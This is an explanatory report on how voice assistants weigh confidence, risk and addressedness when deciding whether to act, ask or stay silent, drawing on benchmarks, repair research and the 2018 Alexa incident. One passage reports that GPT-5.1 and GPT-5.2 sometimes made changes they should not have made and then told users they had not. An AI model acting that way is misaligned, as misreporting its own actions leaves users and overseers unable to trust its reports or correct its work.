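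A model scored a point only if it handled both tasks correctly. A model that always acted, or always refused, would score zero, and one that chose at random would average no more than 25%. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4%, and the average across models was 45.7%. On average, the models went ahead with 81% of the tasks they should have done, but held back on only 59% of those they should not have done.

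The models were no more careful when their actions had consequences. They correctly held back on 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email, and on 61.8% of those that only asked for information. The first figure should be much higher under Latif and colleagues' rule.

In one kind of task, a user asks the model to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next departure. A careful model would look for a seat before cancelling. Some models cancelled first and left the user without a flight when they could not make the new booking, though they reported the problem accurately.

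Successive Claude and Gemini models improved mainly at recognising when to stop. Newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families got worse at this, although they became better at completing tasks. Models released since the test may do better, but the results suggest that developers should measure the two abilities separately.

### If the numbers are wrong

A threshold of 0.97 is useful only if the assistant's confidence is calibrated. Matsnev notes that language-model agents tend to be overconfident, and Latif and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has measured the calibration of audio-native models well across different sound conditions.

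Developers can correct a confidence score with past results. If the assistant was right in only 80% of the cases where it reported 0.9, they can treat 0.9 as 0.8 from then on. But they need to know which past actions were right.

Overconfidence can do more harm than excess caution. An unnecessary question loses the user at most κ, or 0.3 in the example, but the loss from overconfidence grows with the harm a wrong action does. Suppose the assistant reports a confidence of 0.97 for an order that would mean a loss of 10 if wrong, but interpretations with that score are right only 90% of the time. Placing the order is then worth 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while asking is worth 0.7. When a developer does not trust the confidence score, it is therefore safer for the assistant to ask before actions that would do a lot of harm if wrong.

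In a simulation, Latif and colleagues made the recogniser overconfident, so that a true score of 0.55 became about 0.79. With rules that ignored risk, the assistant then carried out wrong high-risk actions in about 7% of cases. With rules that took risk into account, and that the researchers had calibrated or tuned on data, it did so in 0.3% or less. These rules were robust largely because the assistant seldom took a risky action without asking. Under one of them, it acted immediately on fewer than 1% of high-risk requests.

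But the tuned rules asked a question in about 62% of the simulated cases, partly because 40% of the requests were high-risk. When only 10% were high-risk, the rate for one of the rules fell to 35%. In another run, the researchers tuned a rule to maximise average utility without limiting the number of questions. That rule never acted, and asked a question 78% of the time. A fixed penalty per question probably understates how annoying such an assistant would be, because the tenth question of the day is likely to irritate the user more than the first.

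The harm a response might do is also hard to put into numbers. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that a long answer wastes time while a broken door may be permanent, and there is no obvious common unit for the two. Latif and colleagues reply that designers can use categories such as "hard to undo". They built a version with *fuzzy logic*, which lets a confidence score count as partly "medium" and partly "high" and applies written rules such as "if the risk is high and confidence in the content is medium, ask". After tuning, it did about as well as simple thresholds. Without tuning, it did worse than every other rule that considered who was speaking and to whom, so designers still need data even if they describe the harm in words.

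When the simulation had only two clear classes of risk, the best policy was simply to confirm every high-risk action. Many developers could start with this policy.

Another way to set a threshold is to ask users how many extra questions they would answer to prevent one mistake. At a threshold of 0.97, about one interpretation in 37 is wrong, so the assistant asks about 37 questions for each wrong order it prevents. At 0.85, it asks about seven for each mistake. A user who would answer 37 questions to prevent a wrong order, but only seven to prevent a wrong phone call, has in effect chosen a threshold of 0.97 for orders and 0.85 for calls.

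### What developers tell their models to do

Developers' published rules for their models also cover when to act and when to ask. In the October 2025 version of its rules, the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". It should also take extra care with tool calls whose effects are hard to reverse, such as sending an email.

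These instructions refer to the same things as p and C, the chance of a misunderstanding and how much harm acting on it would do. But "as appropriate" leaves the threshold to the model, which lets it adapt to situations nobody foresaw but makes it harder for a developer to test whether it has followed the rule than if the threshold were a fixed number.

OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that, as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. The first of the new version's five main values is faithfulness to human intent. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", covers how a model should use earlier conversations and memories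 to work out what someone wants.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compares the new version with the old one. Context may inform how the model reads a request but should not override the request's details. A voice assistant would therefore use call history to interpret an unclear name, but would not call Anna when the user has plainly said "Hannah". The model should ask for clarification when needed or offer a safer alternative, and it should try to cover the possible meanings of an ambiguous request. This is reasonable for a written answer, but an assistant cannot sensibly call both Anna and Hannah.

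The revised Spec also warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user dictates an angry email that she may regret, the model can mention this to her, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as a decision she has made. This is close to the earlier distinction between recovering a user's intent and overriding it. The model may have a good reason to check with her even when it is sure what she said.

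Users now have more control over the risk because they can explicitly override the instruction to limit and report side effects, which nobody could do before. Mowshowitz regrets the change, though he cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that it makes no practical difference.

He also contrasts the Spec with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. He thinks OpenAI mainly sets out principles and rules of action, while Anthropic puts more weight on character and virtue. An assistant trained either way still has to decide whether 0.75 is enough to place a call.

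An assistant may not always follow the rules its developer publishes. In the 2025 version of the Spec, OpenAI acknowledged that its models did not yet fully follow it. In Liu and colleagues' test, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 sometimes made a change they should not have made, then told the user they had not made it. GPT-5.1 did this in about 10% of the cases where it should have changed nothing, and GPT-5.2 in about 9%.

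## Asking, reading back and repairing misunderstandings

An assistant that asks before acting has to word the question, understand the answer and change the right part of the request. People do this for each other many times an hour, usually without noticing.

### How people repair a conversation

In 1991 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan described conversation as a process of *grounding*, in which the speaker and listener look for evidence, such as a nod or a relevant reply, that the listener has understood well enough for their purpose. "Okay" is enough for a suggestion about lunch, but someone taking down a phone number usually repeats it.

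When something goes wrong in a conversation, people *repair* it. In 1977 the sociologists Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described a preference for self-correction, in which speakers usually fix their own mistakes and a listener who notices a problem tends to prompt the speaker instead of supplying the correction. They also ranked these prompts by strength. "Who?" is stronger than "Huh?" because it shows which part the listener missed, and listeners prefer the strongest prompt they can manage.

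That work was based on English. *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems* (Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues, 2015) tested how far its findings hold in other languages, using recordings of conversations between family and friends in twelve languages, including Mandarin, Siwu and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation, listeners prompted a repair 2,053 times, or about once every 1.4 minutes. Three kinds of prompt made up 92% of cases on average: open requests such as "Huh?", requests about one part such as "Who?", and offers such as "She had a boy?", which the speaker only has to confirm.

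People chose the kind of prompt that suited the problem. In good conditions, an estimated 39% of prompts were open requests, but the figure rose to 78% when noise had interfered with the speaker's words. If the first prompt did not resolve the problem, the chance that the next one would be open fell below 20%. By contrast, an assistant that says "Sorry, I didn't get that" three times in a row keeps making open requests. The prompt and the reply together were about as long as the original remark, partly because a specific prompt spares the speaker from repeating everything.

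### Four ways to check an address

If a user says "send a package to fifteen Oak Street" and the recogniser transcribes "fifteen" as "fifty", the assistant could check the address in four ways.

| Approach | Assistant | User |
|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Sorry, could you say that again?" | "Send a package to fifteen Oak Street." |
| Targeted question | "Fifteen or fifty?" | "Fifteen." |
| Explicit confirmation | "Send a package to fifty Oak Street. Is that right?" | "No, fifteen." |
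| Embedded confirmation | "How heavy is the package for fifty Oak Street?" | "Two kilos, but it's fifteen." |

An open request makes sense when the assistant has recognised almost nothing. Here it makes the user repeat six words that the recogniser got right, and "fifteen" may sound like "fifty" again. A targeted question is quicker, but the assistant can ask it only if it can identify the doubtful word and the alternatives, for example from an N-best list.

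If the assistant is confident that it heard "fifty", it has no reason to ask either question. Explicit confirmation can still catch the error, because the assistant reads the address back whether or not it has doubts. However, it adds an extra exchange every time, even when the address was right.

Embedded confirmation puts the read-back inside the next question, so it takes almost no extra time. But the user has to interrupt the conversation to object, and if she only answers the question, for example with "two kilos", the assistant will take that as agreement with the read-back. *STT Disambiguation in Voice Agents*, Gulati's account of problems with a company's telephone agents, describes the usual advice, which is to use explicit confirmation for payments and bookings and embedded confirmation where little is at stake.

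The wording in the table can also fail because "fifteen" and "fifty" sound as similar in the assistant's voice as in the user's. A user who said "fifteen" may mishear the assistant's "fifty" as "fifteen" and agree to it. To avoid this, OpenAI advises developers using its GPT-Realtime-2 model to have it read numbers back one digit at a time, since "five, zero" is much harder to mistake for "one, five".

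### Spelling and reading back exact details

Current voice models are poor at this kind of checking when they have to decide how to do it. In *Tau-Elicitation*, Ray and Barres (2026) tested them on 200 short calls in which the agent had to fill one gap in a customer's record. The missing values were of ten kinds, including dates, addresses and medicine names, and half of each kind were deliberately hard. A simulated caller gave the value when asked, spelled it on request and corrected any wrong read-back. The agent could submit only one answer, which had to match the correct value exactly.

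An equivalent agent working in text completed all 200 tasks. The voice agents attempted each task once in ordinary conditions, once with heavy noise and a degraded line, and once with interruptions and restarts. The table shows how often they got a task right all three times. In one set of calls, the instructions suggested checking letter by letter when unsure and left the rest to the agent. In the other set, the instructions prescribed a routine of asking, spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming.

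| System | Agent decides how to check | Prescribed routine |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-2, minimal reasoning | 15.0% | 45.5% |
| GPT-Realtime-2, highest reasoning | 20.0% | 38.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 13.5% | about 37% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | about 41% | about 54% |

The routine raised these scores by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call. Extra reasoning did not make up for lacking the routine, and GPT-Realtime-2 scored lower with more reasoning when it had a routine to follow. The four systems succeeded in a single call more often than the table suggests, averaging about 54% without the routine and 79% with it in ordinary conditions. But results varied even under the same conditions. GPT-Realtime-2 passed about three-quarters of the tasks in each of three ordinary runs with the routine, but passed only 103 of the 200 tasks in all three.

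The agents failed mostly after they had started to check a value. When left to decide for itself whether to check, GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest reasoning setting got 69% of values wrong at first. It checked 66% of those errors and repaired only 27% of the ones it checked, or about 12 in every 100 values. Gemini repaired 37% of the errors it checked. Grok checked nearly every value, right or wrong, but repaired just 24% of the errors. Ray and Barres report that the agents often insisted on the wrong value or invented a new one, even though the caller was telling them the right one.

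Values that were wrong at first ended up right in 35% of cases when agents used both a read-back and spelling, compared with 26% with a read-back alone, 24% with spelling alone and 10% with no check. These figures do not prove that combining the methods caused the improvement, because the agents chose when to check and may have treated harder cases differently.

The kind of value made a large difference. Without the routine, the agents succeeded in all three conditions on 60% of dates and 47% of phone numbers, but on only 10% of addresses, 8% of email addresses and 2% of medicines. Dates and phone numbers have a predictable format. Medicine names come from a fixed list, but the agents did not have it. A pharmacy's assistant would have the list and could compare what it heard with the names in stock.

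Results also varied with the caller's voice. In ordinary calls without the routine, the gap between the best and worst of five voices was 27 points for GPT-Realtime-2 at its highest setting, 28 for Gemini and 15 for Grok. The easiest voice differed between systems, and because the five voices shared 200 tasks, some of each gap is probably chance. Only Gemini's results gave statistical evidence of a difference between voices. The agents checked more often when a name was unusual, but none checked more often for the voice it understood worst. A fixed routine at least gives every caller the same number of chances to correct a mistake.

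Calls that need several details are harder still, because one wrong detail makes the whole record wrong. In a smaller experiment with the prescribed routine, agents completed 64% of calls with two or three details when they submitted everything at the end. They completed 82% when software validated each detail and let them try again before moving on. A business can check an account number this way because it can look the number up, but it has no record to check a new delivery address against.

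Ray works for Sierra, which sells customer-service agents, and Barres works for Mercor, which supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. Both companies supported the research and could benefit from a finding that ordinary voice models need extra engineering. But neither made the models tested, and a program scored the calls by comparing database values, so there was little room to score them in the companies' favour. People who reviewed 90 failed calls attributed 81 to the agent and two to the simulated caller.

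### Asking for only the doubtful words

If only one part of a sentence was unclear, the assistant can ask the user to repeat just that part. *Ask, Don't Guess* (Parashar, Jyothi and Sarawagi, 2026) describes PARDON, a system that does this while the person is still speaking. In the parcel example, its standard wording would be "I didn't catch what you said between 'package to' and 'Oak Street'. Could you repeat it?" A language model then uses the reply to replace the doubtful words, but it cannot change the rest of the transcript.

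PARDON estimates whether a repetition would help, rather than whether a word is wrong. Parashar and colleagues trained it on conversations recorded by both a distant microphone and one close to the speaker. Where the same recogniser produced different text from the two recordings, a clearer repetition would probably fix the error. "Joan's" and "Jones" sound identical however clearly the user speaks, so the system should learn not to ask for a repetition in such cases. Asking for the spelling would be more useful.

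PARDON adds up the expected benefit of a repetition over neighbouring words. For each word, this is the number of errors that repeating it is expected to fix, minus a small penalty for making the speaker say it again. PARDON interrupts only if the total for a stretch of words exceeds a further penalty for the interruption. Suppose the penalties are 0.4 for each repeated word and 1 for interrupting. Three damaged words with expected gains of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a total of 2.4 − 1.2 = 1.2, so PARDON asks the speaker to repeat them. A single damaged word with a gain of 0.9 gives 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, so PARDON does not interrupt.

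This is a poor rule for commands, because the single word could be the house number. Like word error rate, the calculation gives "fifteen" and "the" equal weight. A developer could adapt it by giving more weight to names, numbers and negations, where Wang and colleagues found errors most likely to spoil an action.

Parashar and colleagues tested PARDON on recorded office meetings in which the recogniser got 30% of words wrong. It removed 23% of the errors when a clear synthetic voice supplied the repetitions, and 16% when they came from the speaker's close microphone. At dinner parties, where 64% of words were wrong, it removed 18% with the synthetic voice and 13% with the close microphone. Letting a language model correct the N-best list without asking anyone removed only 5% or 6%.

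PARDON had to interrupt about five times per minute of speech to get these results in the meetings. Dingemanse and colleagues counted less than one repair a minute in recordings of people who could hear each other. If it interrupted only a few times every two minutes, PARDON would do little better than automatic correction. But meetings recorded across a room are an extreme case, and someone giving a short command to a nearby phone would probably hear far fewer questions.

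No real speaker answered PARDON's questions, and the published examples include repairs that failed. In one, the recogniser misheard the repetition as well. In another, the recogniser transcribed the reply well enough to restore several missing words, but the language model deleted more of the sentence instead. In others, the system asked about a word that was already right, then removed it. Parashar and colleagues warn that people whose accents the recogniser handles badly may face more interruptions, though they did not measure this.

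### Noticing that something is missing

An assistant can ask about a gap only if it detects the gap. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an unrelated test with a similar name, examined whether audio-native models detect that a crucial word is inaudible. In one recording, a speaker says "I really like Miami" and asks which city the other person likes most. The other person replies "Boston is my favorite city", but the researchers covered "Boston" with noise. When asked for the second speaker's favourite city, the models they describe all named a city anyway.

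The test gave a full point for pointing out the missing information and asking for it, half a point for a general refusal such as "I don't know", and nothing for an invented answer. The table shows scores out of 100 for short conversations.

| Model | Correct answers when the word was audible | Score when it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 99.5 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o | 91.5 | 25.4 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 82.2 | 6.2 |
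| Qwen2.5-Omni | 77.3 | 1.0 |

On longer and noisier recordings, Gemini's score for missing words fell to 11.2, while GPT-4o's rose to 36.2. Telling the models to transcribe the recording before answering did not reliably help. Covering a longer stretch around the word with noise helped most of them, perhaps because a larger gap is easier to notice, or because the shorter burst left traces of the word.

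These models are old now, and the set-up discouraged them from asking, because they were told to answer a question about a recording whose speakers were not there to repeat anything. A model might behave better with a live user. Even so, inventing "Chicago" for an inaudible city is the same mistake as filling in a house number that nobody could have heard, and the user gets no hint that the assistant guessed.

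### Requests that the assistant cannot match

When an assistant cannot match speech to any action with enough confidence, it usually gives a *fallback* response such as "Sorry, I didn't understand. Please rephrase that." In *Not All Fallbacks Are Failures*, Schneider, Mercier and colleagues (2026) studied what people had really said in these cases, using data from a German smartwatch assistant for older and chronically ill people. Over six months, about 6% to 7% of requests from more than 500 users ended in a fallback.

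After removing duplicates and replies to the assistant's own questions, the researchers sorted 3,030 fallback transcripts by hand.

| What the recording contained | Share |
|---|---|
| Speech or noise not meant for the assistant | 70.6% |
| A clear request that the assistant could carry out | 24.1% |
| A clear request that it could not carry out | 3.4% |
| A vague request, or several at once | 1.9% |

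Asking the user to rephrase is therefore seldom the best response. It suits the vague requests, but most of the time the assistant should have said nothing. When the user did want something, the request was clear and within the assistant's abilities in 82% of cases. One user asked whether they had drunk two cups of coffee, and the recogniser wrote "Tasten" (buttons) instead of "Tassen" (cups). A person reading that transcript would know what to do without asking.

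Schneider and colleagues found that small classifiers could do much of this sorting. The best ones correctly separated intended from unintended speech about 91% of the time, then chose the right action or fallback for 84% of the intended requests. They did better than the three small language models in the comparison and ran far faster, which matters on a watch. The researchers argue that developers should treat some sorting errors as more serious than others, because asking the user to clarify a clear request wastes a moment, while acting on background speech can do something nobody wanted.

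The study did not test whether users eventually got what they wanted, and the researchers had to judge users' intentions from transcripts. It also covers only cases where the assistant detected uncertainty, so it would leave out a parcel order for "fifty Oak Street", which the assistant would have accepted.

### When the repair goes wrong

The assistant can mishear the answer to its question. Gulati describes a telephone agent that reset callers' passwords and then asked whether they wanted to try them now or later. Many callers said "now", but the recogniser transcribed it as "no", and the agent ended the call while they were still trying to log in.

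"Now" is so common that a recogniser set to favour it might have added it to sentences where nobody had said it. Gulati instead reworded the question to offer "right away" or "later". Callers tend to repeat words they have just heard, so most of them stopped saying "now". The language model was also instructed to treat a bare "no" as a possible mishearing and ask again. People who mean "no" then have to answer twice, which takes about three seconds.

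The same reasoning applies to "Fifteen or fifty?" The user is likely to answer with one of the two words that the recogniser has just failed to tell apart. "One-five or five-zero?" is better because the two answers sound quite different.

Users can also agree without listening. Suppose an assistant mishears 100 of 1,000 delivery addresses and reads every one back. If users catch 90% of the errors, 10 parcels go to the wrong address. If they have grown used to correct read-backs and catch only half, 50 do, and the assistant records each address as approved by the user. Ray and Barres could not measure this, because their simulated caller corrected every wrong read-back. It also received the agent's words as text, so it could not mishear them. A question with two alternatives is safer, because a distracted "yes" does not answer it and the assistant can detect the problem.

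A user who says "yes" or "mm-hmm" during a read-back may only be showing that they are listening, not agreeing. A model that listens while it speaks will hear this before it has finished, and if it takes the response as consent, it could place an order before the user has heard all the details. A sample prompt in OpenAI's *Prompting GPT-Live* tells the model to treat a brief "mm-hmm" as a sign to keep talking.

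The most serious failure may be to treat a correction as a second request. Van Dam (2025), in *A Multimodal GUI Architecture for Interfacing with LLM-Based Conversational Assistants*, gives the example of a user who says "Transfer 50 euros to Robert" and then "No 40". The user wants to send 40 euros, but if the assistant treats the second remark as a new transfer, Robert receives 90 in total.

To prevent this, van Dam adds an argument called `isNewTransfer` to the tool call. It is false by default, so a follow-up changes the transfer already on the screen. If the user says "Also transfer 50 to Mary", the model should set it to true. If the model wrongly leaves it false, Mary's transfer replaces Robert's on the screen, but the user can see the mistake before any money moves.

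This works only while the first transfer is still a draft. Once the bank has sent the 50 euros, saying "No, 40" can't change the transfer, and the assistant has to recover the money or explain that it can't. In systems such as GPT-Live, where one model talks and another does the work, the correction must also reach the second model in time. OpenAI tells developers to list corrections among the reasons for the speaking model to contact the other one. It adds that a spoken "I'm checking that" does not prove that any work has begun.

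### How many questions are too many

A question is worth asking when the mistakes it prevents matter more than the trouble of answering, as the earlier formula shows. Ray and Barres's routine raised success in ordinary calls by about 25 percentage points and added roughly 25 seconds per call, so each extra correct record took about 100 seconds of callers' time. That seems worthwhile for a delivery address, but most people would rather hear the wrong song and ask again.

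An assistant can save some of this time by explicitly confirming only the details that would do harm if wrong, asking about one word instead of the whole sentence, and checking a value against a database before asking the user. It cannot easily rely on its own judgement of when to check, because the agents in that test checked half or more of the values they already had right and still missed about a third of the wrong ones. Grok missed few of the wrong values, but only because it checked almost everything.

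OpenAI divides actions in a similar way in its advice for GPT-Realtime-2. The model should look things up without asking when the request is clear, unless the search depends on an exact identifier such as an order number. It should confirm before changing an account. Before a payment, it should state the amount, who or what it is for, and the consequence. OpenAI warns against the instruction "Always ask for confirmation before doing anything" because GPT-Realtime-2 may follow it literally and ask permission even to check an order's status.

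The advice for unclear audio allows less guessing than people do when they listen over a noisy channel. If a caller says "Check order three one-" and the line cuts out, the model should say that it heard only part of the number and ask for it digit by digit, rather than search for order 31 or try to work out the rest. It should also avoid repeating the same clarification. This is sensible for an order number, where context offers little help. If an assistant did this for every command, it would ask for clarification even when context makes the meaning clear, as with "two buttons of coffee".

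The rule also depends on the model recognising that the audio was unclear, and small changes in the instruction's wording can affect this. In an earlier guide, OpenAI reports that replacing "inaudible" with "unintelligible" improved how its model handled noisy speech. Developers therefore have to test their prompts with bad recordings as well as clean ones.

Other advice addresses failures that researchers have measured. The model should collect one value at a time, and after a correction it should read back the whole value, since it may have changed the wrong digit. If a search finds nothing, the model should first read out the value it used and ask whether any part is wrong. Fan and colleagues observed a model repeatedly searching with the same misheard value, and this check would break that loop.

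OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) announced the September 10 release to developers of GPT-Live-1, which divides the job differently. The speaking model asks brief clarification questions, but the developer's application has to check that any required confirmation has taken place before it executes an action. Ordinary code is better suited to this check than a prompt because it applies the rule every time. For example, the application could tie each "yes" to the exact recipient and amount that the assistant read out. If the user approved a transfer of 50 and then said "no, 40", the application would discard her approval and hold the transfer until she approved the new amount.

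## Words heard correctly but not meant as a command

Suppose an assistant reads back a 50-euro transfer and then hears a clear "yes". The user may have said it to her daughter, who had just asked whether dinner was ready. The recogniser got the word right, but the assistant would send money she had not agreed to send. A transcript of her words doesn't show whom she was talking to or whether she meant them as a command.

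### The Portland message

In May 2018 a woman in Portland, Oregon, learned that her Amazon Echo, a smart speaker that runs Alexa, had sent a recording of a private conversation to one of her husband's employees in Seattle. Pullen (2018) reports in *Amazon Explains Why Woman’s Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation* that she found out when the employee phoned and told her to unplug her devices. The couple had been discussing hardwood floors, according to CBS News' *Amazon*.

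In a letter to two US senators that July, Amazon (2018) explained that Alexa had misinterpreted the couple's conversation four times in a row.

| What Alexa took the conversation for | What Alexa did next |
|---|---|
| The wake word, which tells the Echo to start listening | Listened for a request |
| A request to send a message | Asked aloud "To whom?" |
| A name in the customer's contact list | Asked aloud whether that contact was right |
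| The answer "right" | Sent the recording |

Tolerance is useful at each step. A strict wake-word detector would ignore many people with unfamiliar accents, and matching an unclear name to the nearest contact lets an assistant find Joan when the recogniser writes "Jones". But the early mistakes made the later ones more likely. Once Alexa had asked "To whom?", a name was the likely reply, so a poor match could be enough. The wake word protected the couple only at the start, because Alexa listens for the answer to its own question without requiring the wake word again.

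Small increases in tolerance at each step multiply. Suppose ten million homes each have one false activation a week, and background talk gets through each of the three later steps one time in 100. It then gets through all three steps ten times a week. If it gets through each step one time in 20 instead, it gets through all three 1,250 times a week. Making each step five times as tolerant makes the final error 125 times as common.

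These numbers are invented, and the real event was rare. Amazon knew of fewer than ten complaints that Alexa had mistaken a conversation for a request to send a message, while customers spoke to Alexa billions of times a month. There may have been more cases, because people who never found out about a message could not complain.

Amazon's letter presents spoken confirmation as a protection against this kind of mistake. The protection failed here because the confirmation relied on the same microphone and conversation as the earlier steps. If Alexa had required a tap on the customer's phone, it could not have mistaken talk about floors for confirmation.

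### Waking by mistake

An Echo listens for its wake word with a small program that compares incoming sound with the word's acoustic pattern. The device keeps only a short stretch of sound in memory and continually overwrites it. Amazon explained in a later letter that the device does not transcribe this sound. When the program finds a match, the device starts sending audio to Amazon's servers, including the fraction of a second before the word. More powerful software there checks for the wake word again and stops processing the audio if it can't confirm the match. In Portland, the conversation presumably passed both checks.

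Any such detector that accepts weaker matches will miss fewer real requests but wake more often by mistake. The second check eases this tradeoff, because the device can accept weaker matches as long as the servers apply a stricter test.

Amazon's letter gives no rate for either error. A related kind of detector judges whether a whole utterance was meant for the device. Latif and colleagues cite *equal error rates* of 9% to 20% for early versions that used only one kind of evidence, such as the sound or the words. At a rate of 10%, the detector misses 10% of real requests and wrongly accepts 10% of other speech.

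An equal error rate of 10% is worse than it sounds, because most speech in a home is not meant for the assistant. Suppose a family makes 20 requests a day and says 200 other things within the assistant's hearing. The detector would accept 18 of the requests and 20 of the other remarks, so more than half of what it accepted would be meant for somebody else.

Some voice agents don't use a wake word once a conversation has begun. *Everything Counts* (2025) points out that an agent relying on silence to detect turns will treat a pause after any audible speech as the end of a turn meant for it. If the user answers a question from her daughter, the agent may answer too.

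### Evidence of who is being addressed

Doubt about *addressedness*, or whether the speech was directed at the assistant, limits the assistant's confidence in the whole action. The assistant needs evidence beyond the words to reduce that doubt.

Speech sounds different when the speaker turns away from a device, which can help an assistant judge whether a command was meant for it. To imitate this, *Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (2025) makes the voice 8 decibels quieter, weakens its high frequencies and adds two faint echoes. The conversation so far also helps. A name spoken just after the assistant asks "To whom?" is probably an answer, unless the people in the room were already talking to each other. A command is less likely to be a real request if it comes from a stranger or is spoken as a mocking imitation.

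In one task from *WearVox*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models distinguish requests to an assistant from *side talk*, speech not meant for it. People wearing smart glasses with several microphones recorded requests and conversations in offices, cafés, streets and parks. The task contained 582 recordings of side talk and 500 requests. The models' accuracy ranged from 47% for Kimi-Audio to 91% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with extra reasoning. If the score covers all 1,082 recordings, a model that never responded would get 54%. The extra reasoning improved Gemini's accuracy by only three percentage points and delayed the start of its response from 1.3 to 2.2 seconds.

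Using several microphones helped more. Lin and colleagues built one version of their own model that received a single channel, which software had combined from all the microphones, and it scored 85.4%. A second version also received the sound from one of the separate microphones and scored 93.9%, which cut the errors by more than half. This is easier with glasses than with most devices because the wearer's mouth is always in the same place, whereas people talk to a kitchen speaker from different positions.

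### The same command from somebody else

*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (Zhang, Hu and Sun, 2026) examines how models respond when the same words come from different speakers. Its test, VGBench, includes 400 cases in which a user begins a conversation and then either the user or a bystander gives a command. The model should carry out the user's command and stay silent for the bystander's. As a check, the researchers also gave the models the same words as text. VGBench also has 223 recordings of people talking to themselves, for which the model should always stay silent.

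| Model | Right tool, user speaking | Right tool, text only | Silent, bystander speaking | Silent, self-talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-Audio-R1.1 | 96% | 97% | 1% | 22% |
| Nemotron-Omni | 84% | 85% | 0% | 29% |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | 80% | 71% | 7% | 69% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 77% | 81% | 1% | 57% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B | 53% | 44% | 14% | 31% |

Step-Audio-R1.1 was the best at choosing the right tool but among the worst at not calling one when it shouldn't. Kimi-Audio was the most likely to stay silent when a bystander spoke, but it also missed about half of the user's own commands.

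The bystander's command came in a different voice, sounded far away and followed a 0.6-second pause, so these results don't show that the models cannot tell voices apart. The models also weren't necessarily wrong by everyday standards, because Zhang and colleagues chose a cautious rule under which only the user may give commands, and only from nearby. That rule suits payments, but most households would want a guest to be able to turn on a light. Negi, Rawat and Jain (2026) make the related point in *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* that identifying a speaker does not establish which commands that person may give.

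After Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-Omni on similar examples, it stayed silent for 73 of 80 bystander commands, up from none, and still chose the right tool for every nearby command from the user. But it had learned partly to ignore distant voices. It stayed silent only half the time when the bystander sounded close, and it ignored 60% of the user's own commands when they sounded far away. Ignoring a distant user is correct under the test's rule, but it would annoy someone calling across a kitchen. A more balanced set of training examples raised the share of nearby bystanders it ignored from 50% to 82.5%.

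Performance on self-talk improved much less, from 50% to 52% after the main training and to 60% after a further stage. When a user mutters "I should really cancel that gym membership" close to the microphone, the model can't use the speaker's identity or distance to rule out a command, so it has to recognise that she is thinking aloud.

### A companion's "no"

A bystander's words can also change a command the user has already begun. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Still Between Us?*, give the example of a user who asks "Should we order the new pasta?" and a companion who replies "No, let's just get the usual." Without the sound of two different voices, this looks like one person's self-correction, and an assistant that has learned to handle "New York, no, Boston" may order the usual.

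Their test, TPI-Bench, has 2,000 such interruptions. The companion's remark may be relevant, for example if he knows that the restaurant has run out of pasta. A model should use helpful information while still answering the user, and ignore the rest. Five models, including GPT-4o's audio version, did this only 19% to 24% of the time. Telling one of them, Qwen2.5-Omni, that several people were in the room raised its score from 24% to 37%, mostly because it began to ignore the second remark whether or not it was useful. Its answers also became slightly less helpful.

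Training on interruptions raised the score to 82%, but the model then detected interruptions where there were none. When Lee and colleagues had one voice speak both parts, the trained model treated 86% of the recordings as interruptions. It had learned to react to words like "no" instead of to the change of voice. An assistant with this fault might ignore a user's own correction, such as "no, Boston", because it attributes the words to someone else.

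The researchers then added training examples in which one person spoke words that could have come from two people. False alarms fell to 16%, and the score on real interruptions stayed at 83%. On 100 recordings of real people, the model scored lower, at 60%, but this was up from 17% before any of this training.

### A separate check before the tool call

Latif and colleagues instead left the model unchanged and added a check between its proposed tool call and the action. They used the smart-glasses recordings of side talk and real requests. An older open model, Qwen2-Audio, proposed the actions. The researchers also asked it whether the speech was directed at the assistant, and used the probability it gave to "yes" as an estimate of how likely that was. The check combined this estimate with the recogniser's confidence and, in most versions, the risk of the action to determine whether the assistant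 should act, ask or stay silent.

Without the check, the model acted on 41% of side talk. With it, the rate fell to between 7% and 10%, depending on the version. The assistant still served 83% to 85% of valid requests, compared with 88% without the check. With the best prompt telling it to stay silent unless the user was addressing it, the model acted on 19% of side talk.

Much of the check's accuracy came from the sound of the speech. When the same model used a transcript to judge whether someone was talking to the assistant, one version of the check let through 22% of side talk, compared with 8% when it used audio, because people often use the same words with each other as with an assistant.

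The main drawback is that the checks led to a question for about a quarter of valid requests. The figures above also assume that every question succeeds. If only 80% do, the share of valid requests served by the version that let through 8% of side talk falls to 79%.

The checks also made the assistant question people who weren't talking to it in 34% to 38% of the side-talk recordings. A recording can't answer, so the test counts these questions only as interruptions. In Portland, the assistant took the couple's conversation as answers to two such questions. An assistant that is unsure whether anyone is addressing it should therefore ask a question that stray talk is unlikely to answer, or stay silent.

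### A "yes" that doesn't mean yes

Even when the user is clearly answering the assistant, her tone can change what her words mean. A sarcastic "Oh yeah, sign me up" means no, and she expects the listener to realise this. A reluctant "fine, cancel it" still means yes. A frightened "yes, send the money" may be a real request that somebody else is forcing her to make.

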